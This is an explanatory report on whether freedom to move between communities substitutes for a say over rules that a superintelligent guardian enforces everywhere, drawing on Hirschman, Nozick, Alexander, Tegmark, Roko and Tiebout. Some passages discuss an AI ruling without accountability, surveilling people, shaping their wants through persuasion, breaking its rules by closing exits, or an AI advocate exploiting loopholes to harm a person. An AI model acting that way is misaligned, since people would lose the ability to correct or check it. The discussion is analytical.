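# Freedom to move between communities as a substitute for a say over a superintelligence's rules

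## What do exit and voice mean, and what is a superintelligent framework?

People who are unhappy with a school, a firm or a government can leave it, or stay and try to change it. Social scientists call leaving *exit* and trying to change things *voice*. Some proposals for living alongside very advanced AI would let people run their own communities under their own laws and move freely between them, while a single AI protects all the communities and enforces a few rules everywhere. Residents would have plenty of exit, but they might have no voice over the rules that apply everywhere. The issue is whether the freedom to move makes up for that.

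### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state goes into decline. His later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (2008), defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve the relationship through communication. Voice therefore includes complaining to a manager, petitioning, protesting in the street and voting.

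Suppose a public school gets worse and the head seems not to mind. A parent can move the child to another school, or can write to the head, organise other parents and stand for the school board. *Taking Voice Seriously* (Schoppa, 2022) recounts that Hirschman also used the example of schools, in answer to the economist Milton Friedman, who wanted to give parents vouchers to spend at the school of their choice. Friedman thought withdrawing a child was the direct way for parents to express a view, and found the political channels "cumbrous". Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

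Exit needs no coordination, because each family decides for itself, but it tells the school only that it has fewer pupils. Voice can tell the school much more, including what has gone wrong and how to fix it, but a single complaint is easy to ignore, so parents usually have to act together. The response also depends on what the organisation is set up to notice. In Schoppa's account of Hirschman, a firm with many competitors watches its sales and improves the product when they drop, while a monopoly has to develop channels for hearing complaints because its customers cannot go elsewhere. A public school that is used to dealing with parents through politics may not react when some of them leave, and its officials may even welcome having fewer complaints. Hirschman also worried that the families who leave are often the ones whose complaints would have been most effective.

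Hirschman used *loyalty* to mean the attachment that keeps some people inside an organisation, working to improve it, when they could leave. A loyal parent keeps the child in the failing school and goes to the board meetings. Critics have found this the weakest of the three concepts. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Schoppa cites, called it an "ad hoc equation-filler", meaning that Hirschman could use it to account for almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions. A parent may complain and stay, complain and leave, leave without complaining, or stay and keep quiet. The last case is important for what follows because a ruler can easily mistake silence for contentment.

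Hirschman described one source of loyalty. Emigrants to the United States had broken ties at home and worked to adjust to a new country, and because they had sacrificed so much, they felt a strong need to like it. Hirschman expected them to put off admitting any doubts. When the doubts became too strong to suppress, some of them used voice with unusual force to make the country live up to its image. If moving required almost no sacrifice, this source of loyalty would presumably be weaker.

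### Zones and a guardian

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, from engineering to persuasion. If one emerged well ahead of any rival, it could hold more power than all the world's governments and keep the peace between them or rule in their place.

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a world under a system of this kind. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, including religious sectors, a sector for learning, one for pleasure and one with no local rules. Universal rules forbid people in every sector to harm one another, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence. Sectors can add local rules that express their own moral values. The AI carries out every punishment itself, because a human who punished another would break the universal rule against harm. Outside the prison sector,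 anyone who breaks a local rule may choose permanent banishment instead of the punishment. The AI teaches children in every sector that they are free to move to another, and fast transport makes moving easy.

Tegmark's version is one of several. Another is the writer Scott Alexander's Archipelago, a world of small and varied societies. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, by unifixion, describes the Archipelago's central body as having the narrow task of protecting everyone's right to leave.

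The political structure does not depend on AI. In *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* (1996), the economist James Buchanan argued for a federation in which the central government does little beyond protecting people and keeping the whole territory open to trade and movement. States or provinces do everything else, and compete for residents somewhat as firms compete for customers. Buchanan's reason was that politics is coercive by nature, since every member of a political unit has to live with the same decisions. A dissatisfied buyer can go to another seller, but a dissatisfied citizen has no such option unless a constitution creates it, and Buchanan gave the central government the job of guaranteeing it.

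This report considers an arrangement in which a superintelligence takes the place of that central government. Each community with its own local rules is a *zone*, the AI is the *guardian*, the rules it enforces in every zone are the *common rules*, and the arrangement as a whole is the *framework*. In a democracy, voters can remove the people who make up a central government like Buchanan's, but a guardian need not face any election.

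Three imaginary zones will make this easier to follow. In Abbey a council of clergy makes the law, forbids alcohol and closes the shops on holy days. Orchard has an elected assembly, high taxes and generous public services. A company owns Harbour and leases plots to anyone who can pay; its few local laws mostly concern contracts. The guardian enforces three common rules in all of them:

- No zone may use violence against another.
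- Nobody may build a rival superintelligence.
- Anyone may leave any zone at any time.

The guardian's designers wrote these rules, and no resident of Abbey, Orchard or Harbour has a vote on them. The rules cover less than Tegmark's universal rules, which protect every person from harm by any other. The guardian will stop Abbey from attacking Harbour, but it lets Abbey decide how severely to punish a drinker, whose only protection under the common rules is the right to leave.

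Suppose a brewer in Abbey objects to the law on alcohol. She can petition the council, or she can move to Harbour and open a brewery. An engineer in Harbour objects to the ban on building a superintelligence, perhaps because he thinks he could build a better guardian than the present one. He is also free to move, but the ban applies in Orchard and Abbey too. Tegmark's world contains people in the engineer's position. Some scientists there dislike the same ban, gun enthusiasts dislike the ban on weapons, and some groups resent the AI's limits on how many children they may have. Others wish that humans had more freedom to shape their society, but don't say so because they think it would be suicidal to challenge the machine. They stay and say nothing despite their discontent, which is the fourth of Barry's combinations.

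Zones can still give their residents a voice. Orchard holds elections, and its residents may well have more influence over local law than citizens of a large country have over national law. Buchanan made this argument for small political units. One vote is more likely to decide an election among a hundred people than among a million, and a winning coalition is easier to form in a small group. Buchanan thought this was a good reason to divide power even if nobody ever moved. But Orchard's residents can influence only what their assembly controls, and the assembly cannot amend a common rule.

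### Leaving a zone and leaving the framework

The brewer's move from Abbey to Harbour is an *internal exit* because she changes zones but stays under the guardian. An *external exit* would take her out of the framework. Hirschman's history of American migration contains both kinds. The settlers who left Europe escaped its governments. Their descendants, when dissatisfied, could move again within the country, at first to the frontier. A family that moved from Massachusetts to Ohio in the 1820s came under new state laws but remained under the same Congress.

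Buchanan likewise wrote of exit "both internal and external" as a constraint on political control. But an earlier article by Buchanan and Faith used "internal exit" to mean secession, whereas in this report a zone that seceded from the framework would be making an external exit. Rota Graziosi (2003) wrote a correction to that article in *The theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*.

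External exit could take two forms, emigration and secession. The essay *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* draws this distinction from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Emigrants escape a state's authority by crossing its border, without challenging its authority over everyone else. Secessionists stay where they are and try to remove themselves and the land they occupy from the state's authority. A guardian makes both difficult. If it covers the whole Earth, emigrants have nowhere on Earth to go. If Harbour seceded, the ban on rival superintelligences would no longer bind anyone there, so a guardian tasked with enforcing that ban everywhere could hardly let Harbour go. The rule that anyone may leave any zone therefore guarantees only internal exit.

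James Buchanan also described "virtual exit", which is weaker than either. People who cannot leave may still see that other governments do things differently, and this can change what they demand at home. He thought the sight of Western life had been critical to the revolutions in Central and Eastern Europe between 1989 and 1991, and asked how much safer the communist governments would have been if all of Europe had been communist. Residents of Abbey can look at Orchard and draw conclusions about their own council, but they have no second framework to compare with the one they live under.

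### A question about effects and a question about right

Whether freedom to move makes up for having no say involves two questions. The first is whether people's ability to move leads their rulers to rule better. The second is whether people who could have moved but stayed have thereby made their rulers' authority legitimate, meaning that the rulers are entitled to make rules and the people have some duty to obey.

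Whether a government responds to departures and whether it has a right to rule are separate questions. Harbour's company may cut its rents every time tenants leave, but one could still doubt that it had any right to govern them. Orchard's assembly might ignore departures entirely and still have a strong claim to rule, because the residents elected it. Each question applies both to a zone's own government and to the framework above all the zones, and an answer at one level may not hold at the other.

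Buchanan's argument about the effects of exit shows how easy it is to confuse the levels of government. He held that a right to leave, guaranteed by the central government, would limit the power of state and provincial governments to exploit their citizens. Few people would have to move, because a government that fears losing the few who are close to leaving has to treat everyone better, including those who would never consider it. If that is right, Abbey's council has a reason to be careful. But the argument does not apply to the central government, because people remain under it when they change provinces. Buchanan relied on a constitution with strict limits to restrain the central government, and he believed those limits had failed in the United States. In his account, the Civil War ended secession as an effective check on federal power, and in the twentieth century all three branches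 of government departed from the constitutional guarantees that had protected the states.

Buchanan's definition of coercion is a useful test on the question of right. In his sense, people are coerced when they are made to do or put up with something they would not voluntarily agree to. Someone who agrees to pay taxes to enforce laws against theft, provided that everyone else is under the same constraint, has given up some liberty but remains sovereign. The brewer who knows Abbey's law and stays, though she could move to Harbour, has perhaps agreed to something. It is much harder to say what the engineer has agreed to by staying, because the ban he lives under holds wherever he could go.

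All of this assumes that the guardian does what its designers built it to do. Tegmark makes a similar assumption in his story, where the makers hand over control only after working out how to make the AI want a flourishing human society. The assumption is very large, but without it there is little to compare, because neither exit nor voice would be secure. Everyone in Tegmark's world wears a device through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them. A guardian with similar powers that broke its rules could close the road from Abbey to Harbour or ignore the result of a vote. Even if the guardian keeps to the common rules, they could still be bad or open to interpretation. For example, a perfectly faithful guardian might enforce a ban on rival superintelligences so broad that it rules out useful medical software, and patients in all three zones would be unable to escape the ban by moving.

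## Who has proposed many free communities under one protector, and who sets its rules?

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known version in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), before anyone had proposed putting an AI in charge. He began with a thought experiment in which people can leave a community without difficulty or loss, and then asked how much of it could work in the real world.

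### A world that anyone can leave

Nozick imagines a person who can create any world she likes, with any inhabitants. Those inhabitants have the same power, so any who dislike her world can leave and create their own, which their inhabitants can leave in turn. Nozick calls a world that all its inhabitants may leave an *association*, and one that some of them may not leave an *east-berlin*. Many associations would break up as people left, and Nozick asks what the lasting ones would have in common.

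For a start, they would have no tyrants. If the woman made herself absolute monarch and exploited everyone else, her subjects would be better off in a copy of her world without her and would leave for it together. In general, a lasting association cannot contain a group of people who would each do better in an association made up only of that group. This is close to what game theorists call the *core*, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on by going off alone.

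Competition between associations then settles what each person gets. A group will admit a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to have her. Suppose she is worth 100 to each of many groups. If one offers her 60, another can gain by offering 70, and the bidding continues until somebody offers her close to 100. The groups can't agree to keep offers low, because she can always imagine another bidder. Nozick concludes that people receive what they add to their association, unless everyone in it accepts some other principle, such as equal shares. Anyone who disagreed with that principle would leave. He admits that a principle might have unanimous support and still be "quite atrocious".

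Nozick did not prove that any lasting association exists. For example, if a community's total benefits grow with the square of its membership, ten people share 100 and get 10 each, while twenty share 400 and get 20 each, so everyone keeps leaving for somewhere bigger. In his thought experiment, the creator of a world could also imagine inhabitants who want above all to be her slaves, and no rival world could tempt them away. Nozick therefore rules out worlds whose creator has knowingly arranged the inhabitants' wants this way. That rule is easy to add to a thought experiment, but a superintelligence skilled in persuasion might be able to arrange the wants of real people, and then their freedom to leave would protect them from very little.

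### Nozick's framework and its central authority

Nozick lists four ways in which the real world differs from the model. People cannot create neighbours at will, so a community may fail for lack of members. Communities interfere with each other and need some means of settling disputes. Finding out about other places and moving to them takes time and money. And some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. The result is a society with many communities. People can join a community if its members accept them, shape it as they wish, and leave it. Nozick called this *the framework*.

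Nozick had two main reasons for relying on exit. The first was that people differ too much for any one society to suit them all, and he invited readers to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha living in the same utopia. The second was that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, nobody would know enough to design it from scratch. He thought it better to let people try out many kinds and abandon the ones that disappoint them. He called this a *filter device*, as opposed to a *design device*, and people's departures do much of the filtering.

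The communities themselves need not be free. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the examples of a community with private property, one run as a kibbutz, and one that puts a particular form of worship at the centre of public life. Nozick allows them to censor books and restrict sexual behaviour. A commune may also refuse to let members keep their earnings while they stay, although he thinks a nation has no right to impose equal sharing on its citizens. He thinks they differ because members of a small community cannot avoid confronting each other's conduct, and because they can own their land jointly, which citizens of a nation do not. On this view, Abbey may ban alcohol within its borders, but a guardian may not ban it everywhere.

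Nozick saw that this latitude could be hard on people who were already settled. Telling newcomers not to join if they dislike the rules is more reasonable than telling lifelong residents to leave when the rules change. He suggests that, before joining, people can insist that the community promise to compensate them if it departs from an agreed structure, so that they can use the money to move.

Nozick would have a central authority stop communities from invading each other, settle conflicts that they cannot settle peacefully, and protect each person's right to leave. He asks how people would select this authority and make sure that it does only what it is supposed to do. These questions matter most for a guardian, but he sets them aside, saying he has nothing to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. Leaving them to that literature was reasonable in 1974, but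 it is about governments made up of people, who depend on other people to carry out their orders.

He didn't want to fix the details of the common rules permanently, and suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from one another. But the framework should be "fixed as voluntary", which means that no majority may turn it into a system that forces people into one way of life. Individuals may sign away their own freedom, in his view even by selling themselves into slavery, but not anybody else's.

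Nozick justifies this fixed point with a philosophical argument rather than a vote. Earlier in the book he argues that individuals have rights, that a minimal state protecting people against force, theft and fraud respects those rights, and that any larger state violates them. The framework is this same minimal state. A resident who rejects the argument still has to live under the common rules. Nozick expected most utopians to accept the framework anyway, because each could pursue a favourite scheme within it. The exception is the "imperialistic" utopian, who wants to force everyone into one pattern.

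### Islands without a ruler

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas took a more radical view in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictured a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration, each with its own authority, where people may form whatever associations they like. Freedom of association implies the freedom to leave, which is the one basic protection members have against their group. Kukathas relied on it because people disagree deeply about how to live, and he thought it worse to force them to act against their conscience than to tolerate groups whose practices outsiders find repellent.

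The common rules therefore contain very little. Kukathas did not want a state to enforce a shared idea of justice inside the islands, even a modest liberal one. Nor did he want any single power to control the law under which the islands coexist. Even a guardian that enforced exactly the rules he favoured would fit his view badly, because one system would hold all the power he wanted to keep dispersed.

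Another design with no common ruler comes from the far right. In *Patchwork* (Moldbug, 2008), Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, proposed replacing existing governments with tens or hundreds of thousands of sovereign mini-countries, each owned by a joint-stock company. Yarvin describes the design as "all 'exit,' no 'voice'" in a passage that his critic Kevin Carson quotes. The companies would govern without regard to residents' opinions, and residents who disliked their government should move. *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) places the scheme in a wider movement that hopes to break nation states into small "gov-corps".

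Yarvin relies on exit because he treats residents as customers, and a company loses income when its customers leave. Defenders of the design add that a government that needs nobody's approval has little reason to control what people think, so residents might give up political freedom but gain freedom of thought. Carson replies that people without the capital to found a state would be free only to choose which lord rules them.

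Harbour could be a Patchwork country, except that the guardian requires its company to let residents leave. Yarvin's companies are sovereign, so no one above them can enforce a right to leave. If a company decided that its most productive residents were worth more as captives, those residents would have to rely on its shareholders to disagree. Patchwork avoids the problem of an unaccountable protector because it has no protector, but the freedom to move then depends on the companies it is supposed to discipline.

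### UniGov and its growing list of tasks

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, a 2014 post on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, again includes a protector. In it, a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives found one community, social justice activists another, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts out at work. Most communities have a charter that states their ideals and sets up a government, ranging from absolute monarchy to direct democracy.

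The wizard then creates a world authority called UniGov. Its first job is to prevent war, with an army to which every community contributes. It also handles harm that crosses borders, so it can force an island to cut carbon emissions that threaten the others. It protects communities from unwanted information as well. For example, nobody may import television sets into a community that wants to live without television. UniGov also runs a capital city that must admit anyone.

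UniGov's most important task concerns children. Alexander imagines a conservative Christian couple whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can get a free ticket to another island at the nearest UniGov embassy, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to stop her. Since a young child may not know that leaving is possible, UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community to describe the others. It also taxes people who exploit the system by moving. For example, parents who settle on a high-tax island with excellent schools and leave when their children have finished must pay extra tax in their new home.

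Alexander wanted to escape arguments about what counts as harm. Liberal societies let people do as they like unless they harm others, which works well as long as harm means violence or theft. Once it includes indirect effects on society, such as those of cigarette advertising or pornography, every faction can claim that its opponents' way of life is harmful, and he saw no end to the dispute. On separate islands, each faction could live by its own answer. He also thought that leaving was a remedy for oppression when argument had failed. He mentioned the Jews who left Eastern Europe and Black Americans who left the South, and suggested that factory owners whose workers could all leave would soon offer better terms.

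UniGov's duties still leave the communities much to disagree about. Somebody has to decide whether a broadcast counts as contamination, which ways of raising a child are abusive, and what belongs in the "non-brainwashed" account of the world that every child hears. Abbey's clergy and Orchard's assembly would answer each question differently. They can set their own rules on alcohol but must accept a shared curriculum, and Alexander gives neither of them a vote on it. In his story the wizard made the original choices, and the islanders are proud of UniGov and mostly happy to pay for it.

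Critics of Archipelago have objected to this part. The islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say, and the essay does not explain who serves in its army, who writes its lessons or what would check its power. The best reply is that Archipelago is meant as a comparison for the real world rather than as a constitution. Alexander calls it a pure case and uses it to judge small changes, such as whether a Canadian province should accredit a conservative Christian law school with strict rules on sex. The reply is fair for the law school, which is already subject to Canada's courts and elected governments, but it doesn't help someone who wants to build UniGov.

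Alexander also worried that people might not use a right to leave: "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" Americans can move between fifty states with little trouble, and many say they prefer Canada's policies, but few people move for political reasons. He proposed looking for exit where it is easier, especially in online communities, where people can already choose much of their company and the norms they live by.

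### Protectors built from software

In Tegmark's story, a superintelligence does the wizard's work and much more. This "benevolent dictator" is one of twelve futures in *Life 3.0*, and Conn (2017) summarises all twelve in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. UniGov lets people found communities, whereas Tegmark's AI designed the sectors itself. It aims to work out what utopia would be for creatures with our evolved preferences and to provide it. The sectors exist partly because the AI's makers built it to value human diversity, and partly because sectors help accommodate incompatible moral views.

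Tegmark writes that anyone who suffers does so by free choice, since people can choose between so many ways of life and the AI meets all their material needs. His own example of banishment makes this hard to accept. Two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. If they leave to avoid prison, they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. They have to choose between these two losses because of a rule that the AI enforces.

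Some residents in the same story resent the universal rules, while others complain that the AI permits too much. The second group are outraged by what goes on in other sectors, worry that their children will move there, and would like to impose their morality everywhere. They are Nozick's imperialistic utopians, who cannot get what they want under any arrangement of this kind. Movement also changes the system in a way its designers may not have wanted. More and more people drift to the sectors that supply whatever they ask for, and many of them find their lives pleasant but pointless.

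The same book describes a far more limited guardian, the "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another while interfering as little as possible. It would leave people to govern themselves, but it would not stop them from causing great suffering or help residents leave a brutal zone. Both machines would follow their instructions, and they would enforce different things only because their makers made different decisions before switching them on.

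The most individual version gives each person a separate world from the start, so it relies less on people moving between communities. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) imagines an AI "advocate" for every human, which works out what that person would want on reflection and builds them a private utopia. Roko argues for separating people on the grounds that most conflict comes from proximity. People who live far apart rarely attack each other, so separate utopias should need fewer police.

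Some rules still apply to everyone. They would forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it, and using a utopia as a weapon. Roko suggests that an AI-assisted negotiation might settle the rules when the system starts. In a comment on Roko's post, Thomas Cederborg argues that such rules would not protect people from advocates much cleverer than the people who wrote the rules. Suppose Bob's moral code requires punishing heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate may not torture Steve, but it could create OldSteve, a person Steve might have become, who believes he has a duty to exist and therefore consents to being created. OldSteve then suffers terribly because of the way his own mind works. No one has tortured him, but Steve regards him as a version of himself and would be horrified. Roko answers that Bob's advocate should not know that Steve exists. That would block this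 attack, but Roko concedes that an advocate could still invent new people and harm them slightly in ways the rules just barely allow.

Roko also expects people to haggle over what rights they have in each other's utopias, and proposes a way to settle these disputes that is meant to give people some say over what others do. Anyone could block an activity by giving up as many resources as it uses, and the system would then destroy both sets of resources. Both sides would lose the same amount in a fight, so they would have a reason to negotiate. Cederborg objects that some people need very little, so a frugal majority could disenfranchise everyone else. If everyone starts with an equal share, a 55 percent majority could give up 45 of its 55 units to destroy the other side's 45, and live on the remaining 10.

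### How widely people share the idea

Many writers on life after advanced AI have arrived at a similar idea. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, reviews work by people in AI alignment, effective altruism and related communities, and judges that Nozick's "meta-utopia" is arguably the closest thing they have to a consensus. Because these communities are small and read each other's work, their agreement is weak evidence of what most people would accept, but it does make designers of a future system more likely to choose this model.

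Ramsahoye sorts the possible outcomes by two variables. *Cultural integrity* is how well a community passes on its own way of life, and *membrane permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. They produce four futures:

- If both are high, distinct communities persist and people can move between them. Ramsahoye calls this "meta-utopian uplift".
- If integrity is high and permeability low, every community is sealed and its members cannot get out.
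- If integrity is low and permeability high, one culture spreads until it has replaced the rest.
- If both are low, communities lose their identity behind closed borders and stagnate.

Ramsahoye treats freedom of movement as perhaps the most important measure of success, because it prevents communities from trapping their members and exposes them to better moral ideas. But open borders also help an aggressive culture spread, while closed ones imprison people. Ramsahoye would allow outside intervention, preferably without violence, against a regime that suppresses the right to leave. Cultures bent on expansion would be contained and, if that failed, excluded or even eliminated, so the common rules are far from minimal for them.

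Ramsahoye is also unusual in giving people a way to help make the common rules. The proposal, a variation on UniGov, is a democratic world federation with a parliament in which AI agents speak for different cultures. One candidate institution, the Internet Government, would represent perspectives instead of people. That might serve Abbey, whose clergy have a well-developed doctrine for an agent to learn. But few of the Harbour engineer's neighbours share his objection to the ban on rival superintelligences, and it isn't obvious which agent would argue for him or whether he could dismiss an agent that argued badly.

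*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups proposals like these under the label "liberal pluralist". They share the principle that nobody may impose values on others, not even a superintelligence confident that it has found the right ones. The freedom to leave enforces this principle by keeping people from being trapped in someone else's utopia. Liberal pluralists would not object if everyone freely chose the same way of life.

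The survey also lists the conditions for this to work. There must be enough room and resources for communities to remain separate, and competition must not gradually make them all alike. People must still be able to leave when others are vastly more powerful, although the survey notes that they cannot leave whoever guarantees that ability. Liberty must outweigh the benefits of spreading good values by force. People must also be able to agree on the framework even though they disagree about nearly everything else.

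The last assumption is important because the lack of a vote on the common rules would matter much less if everyone had agreed to them. But Nozick expects imperialistic utopians to refuse, many residents in Tegmark's story would refuse too, and Ramsahoye plans for cultures that only pretend to accept. Roko's negotiation comes closest to asking people beforehand, but later generations will live under its results without having taken part.

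| Proposal | What people may choose | What is fixed for everyone | Who fixes it | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Any community that will admit them, or a new one | No invasion or forced membership; a right to leave | A theory of individual rights | Details can; its voluntary character cannot |
| Kukathas | Any association | Toleration and freedom to leave | No single power | Not by any one authority |
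| Moldbug | Which company to live under | Nothing above the companies | Each company, for its own territory | Only by each company; residents can move |
| Alexander | Any island, or a new one | Peace, limits on spillovers, child-rearing laws, taxes, free exit | The wizard, then UniGov | No procedure given |
| Tegmark | Any sector the AI has designed | No harm, weapons or rival superintelligence; limits on births | The AI and its makers | Not by residents |
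| Roko | A private utopia | No unwanted torture; no utopias used as weapons | Possibly a negotiation at the start | Perhaps, by bargaining or paying to block |
| Ramsahoye | Any community, or a new one | Free entry and exit; containment of expansionist cultures | A world federation with AI representatives | Yes, by deliberation |

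## How well does moving between communities give people the rules they want?

Nearly all of these designs depend on people finding a community that suits them and moving there. The legal scholar Ilya Somin has argued that they would choose well. He thinks *foot voting*, or choosing a government by choosing where to live, produces better-informed decisions than elections do.

### One vote in sixty million

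In *The case for empowering Americans to vote with their feet*, published in The Week, Somin puts the average voter's chance of changing the result of a US presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. The odds are better in swing states and in local elections. If the right president would be worth $10,000 to a voter, the expected value of that voter's ballot at those odds is about a sixtieth of a cent, too little to justify a weekend spent reading about tax policy. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Somin concludes that most people are perfectly rational to give politics little attention.

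A person's choice of where to live, by contrast, settles what that person gets. In *Democracy and Political Ignorance*, Somin argues that foot voters know this, and so look for information and weigh it more carefully. The brewer thinking of leaving Abbey will find out what Harbour charges for a lease before she moves, because she will bear the consequences of any mistake.

The argument is strongest for people who have no vote. In *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, Somin replies to Thierer that about a third of the world's population lives under authoritarian governments, and that emigration is probably their only hope of making any political choice. The residents of Abbey, whose clergy answer to nobody, would be in much the same position if they couldn't leave.

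An informed vote is worth more to people who care about others. If the right president would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing that about is worth $5,000 to the country, which gives a public-spirited citizen a good reason to read about tax policy. Somin can reply that few people behave this way. But foot voting leaves out this concern for others. The council can learn from the brewer's move what she wants for herself, but not what she thinks it owes the drinkers who stay.

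### Tiebout's model

Somin's argument concerns one person's incentives. The standard theory of what happens when everybody can move comes from the economist Charles Tiebout. According to Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, Tiebout first suggested the idea in a graduate seminar in the early 1950s, so jokingly that the professor, Richard Musgrave, could not tell how serious he was.

The seminar was about public goods, such as flood defences and street lighting, which benefit everyone in an area whether or not they have paid. A government would like to know how much people value these goods so that it can provide the right amount and tax people accordingly. But anyone who expects to be taxed according to their answer has a reason to understate how much they value the goods and let others pay. Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that no market could solve this problem.

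Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this conclusion for national spending but not for local spending. A family cannot use Orchard's schools without living in Orchard and paying its taxes, so a family that moves there has shown what it wants. His model makes seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, have settled tastes, and go to the community that suits them best.
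2. They know what every community offers and what it charges.
3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not restrict where anyone lives. Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm another community.
6. Each package of services has an ideal population, at which the cost per resident is lowest.
7. Communities below their ideal size try to attract people, those above it try to lose them, and the rest try to stay as they are.

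The sixth assumption holds only if a community has some resource it cannot expand. In Tiebout's example, a town's 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach to satisfy their tastes. If the town has 600 yards, doubling its population would leave it 400 yards short, so other people with the same tastes will need another town.

To illustrate the model, suppose 300 households are choosing between three zones, Harbour, Abbey and Orchard, and care only about taxes and public services. Each zone works best with 100 households. Harbour charges $1,000 a year and provides roads and police. Abbey charges $3,000 and adds clinics and basic schools. Orchard charges $6,000 and has excellent schools, libraries and parks. The households are 100 single people, 100 retired couples and 100 families with children. The table shows what each package is worth to each group per year, and what remains after tax.

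| Household | Harbour, tax $1,000 | Abbey, tax $3,000 | Orchard, tax $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single person | Worth $2,000, leaving $1,000 | Worth $3,000, leaving $0 | Worth $4,000, losing $2,000 |
| Retired couple | Worth $3,000, leaving $2,000 | Worth $7,000, leaving $4,000 | Worth $9,000, leaving $3,000 |
| Family | Worth $4,000, leaving $3,000 | Worth $9,000, leaving $6,000 | Worth $14,000, leaving $8,000 |

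The single people go to Harbour, the retired couples to Abbey and the families to Orchard. Their combined gain is $1.3 million a year. If one government had to give all 300 households the same package, a majority would choose Abbey's, because the retired couples and families prefer it to Harbour's, and the retired couples and single people prefer it to Orchard's. The combined gain would then be $1 million a year. Sorting adds $300,000 a year, all of it to the single people and the families, whose preferred packages would have lost the vote.

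Moving also makes it expensive for people to lie about what they want. A family could tell a tax inspector that it has no interest in schools, but to get Harbour's low taxes it would have to live there, and it would be $5,000 a year worse off than in Orchard.

Moving costs can keep people from the community they prefer. If all the households start in Abbey and a move costs the equivalent of $1,500 a year, the families still leave for Orchard because they gain $2,000. The single people would gain only $1,000 by going to Harbour, so they stay, and Abbey's council may think they like it there. Tiebout recognised that higher moving costs worsen the match between people and services. But he noted that shoppers also have to travel to buy things, and nobody takes that as proof that markets fail.

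None of the three governments in the example has done anything to please anyone. Tiebout's main model assumes that each community's taxes and services are fixed and that people find the ones they like. He made a separate claim about discipline, that a city manager whose costs are higher than those of similar towns will soon be out of a job. The first claim can hold without the second, because with enough zones people can find rules they like even if no government cares about pleasing them. Discipline works only if a government minds losing people, and Abbey's clergy may be glad if the brewer leaves.

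Helsley (2003), in *Urban Political Economics*, says that mobility takes the place of politics in this theory, so nobody needs to win an argument about schools if some community already has the schools they want. Tiebout also considered an extreme version with an unlimited number of communities and no ideal size, and saw that everyone might end up in a municipality of one. He thought this solution was trite and set it aside, but Roko's private utopias come close to adopting it.

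### Where the theory breaks

Tiebout made his case mostly in words, and economists later tried to prove it. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) produced a rigorous version in which people sort themselves efficiently, but its assumptions make local public goods essentially private, more like haircuts than flood defences. When he relaxed those assumptions, he constructed examples in which people never settle and others in which they settle in a wasteful arrangement. He concluded that the idea does not lead to a satisfactory general theory. In *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, Joseph Stiglitz found that competition between communities can produce the wrong number of communities, with the wrong people in them and the wrong services.

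People could get stuck even if they are free to move. Suppose two zones each have 50 music lovers and 50 sports fans, and each splits its budget evenly between a concert hall and a stadium. Nobody has a reason to move, because the zones offer the same things. If all the music lovers gathered in one zone and all the sports fans in the other, everyone would have twice as much spent on what they enjoy. Parents can take a child out of a bad school without coordinating with other parents, but the music lovers and sports fans would have to move together.

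In other cases people keep moving. If a zone pays for its services by taxing income, its richer residents can save money by starting another zone without the poorer ones. The poorer residents then have a reason to follow, and the richer ones have a reason to leave again. Thomas Nechyba calls this the musical chairs problem in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Land Policies and Their Outcomes* (2007). Zone size can also keep people moving. If 20,000 people want a zone that works best with 13,000, the 7,000 left over have to pay more each for the same services, and will keep trying to get into the full zone or to lure people out of it. Epple and Nechyba report in *Fiscal Decentralization* that this second problem disappears in models where each group is tiny compared with the whole population.

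That result comes from models of clubs, whose members share something such as a swimming pool but do not govern territory. Tiebout's reasoning works well for clubs, but communities have an additional problem because they occupy land, which unhappy owners can't move elsewhere.

In 1981, the economists Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz used a model to test an argument Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan had made a year earlier, that competition would restrain even a government that wanted only to enrich itself, because people and businesses would flee its taxes. In the model, all households are alike, and every local government taxes housing purely for its own profit, knowing what rates the others have set. Competition limits the profit but, as Epple and Nechyba explain, never eliminates it, even with an infinite number of jurisdictions, unless the supply of land and housing in each one can expand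 freely whenever people will pay slightly more.

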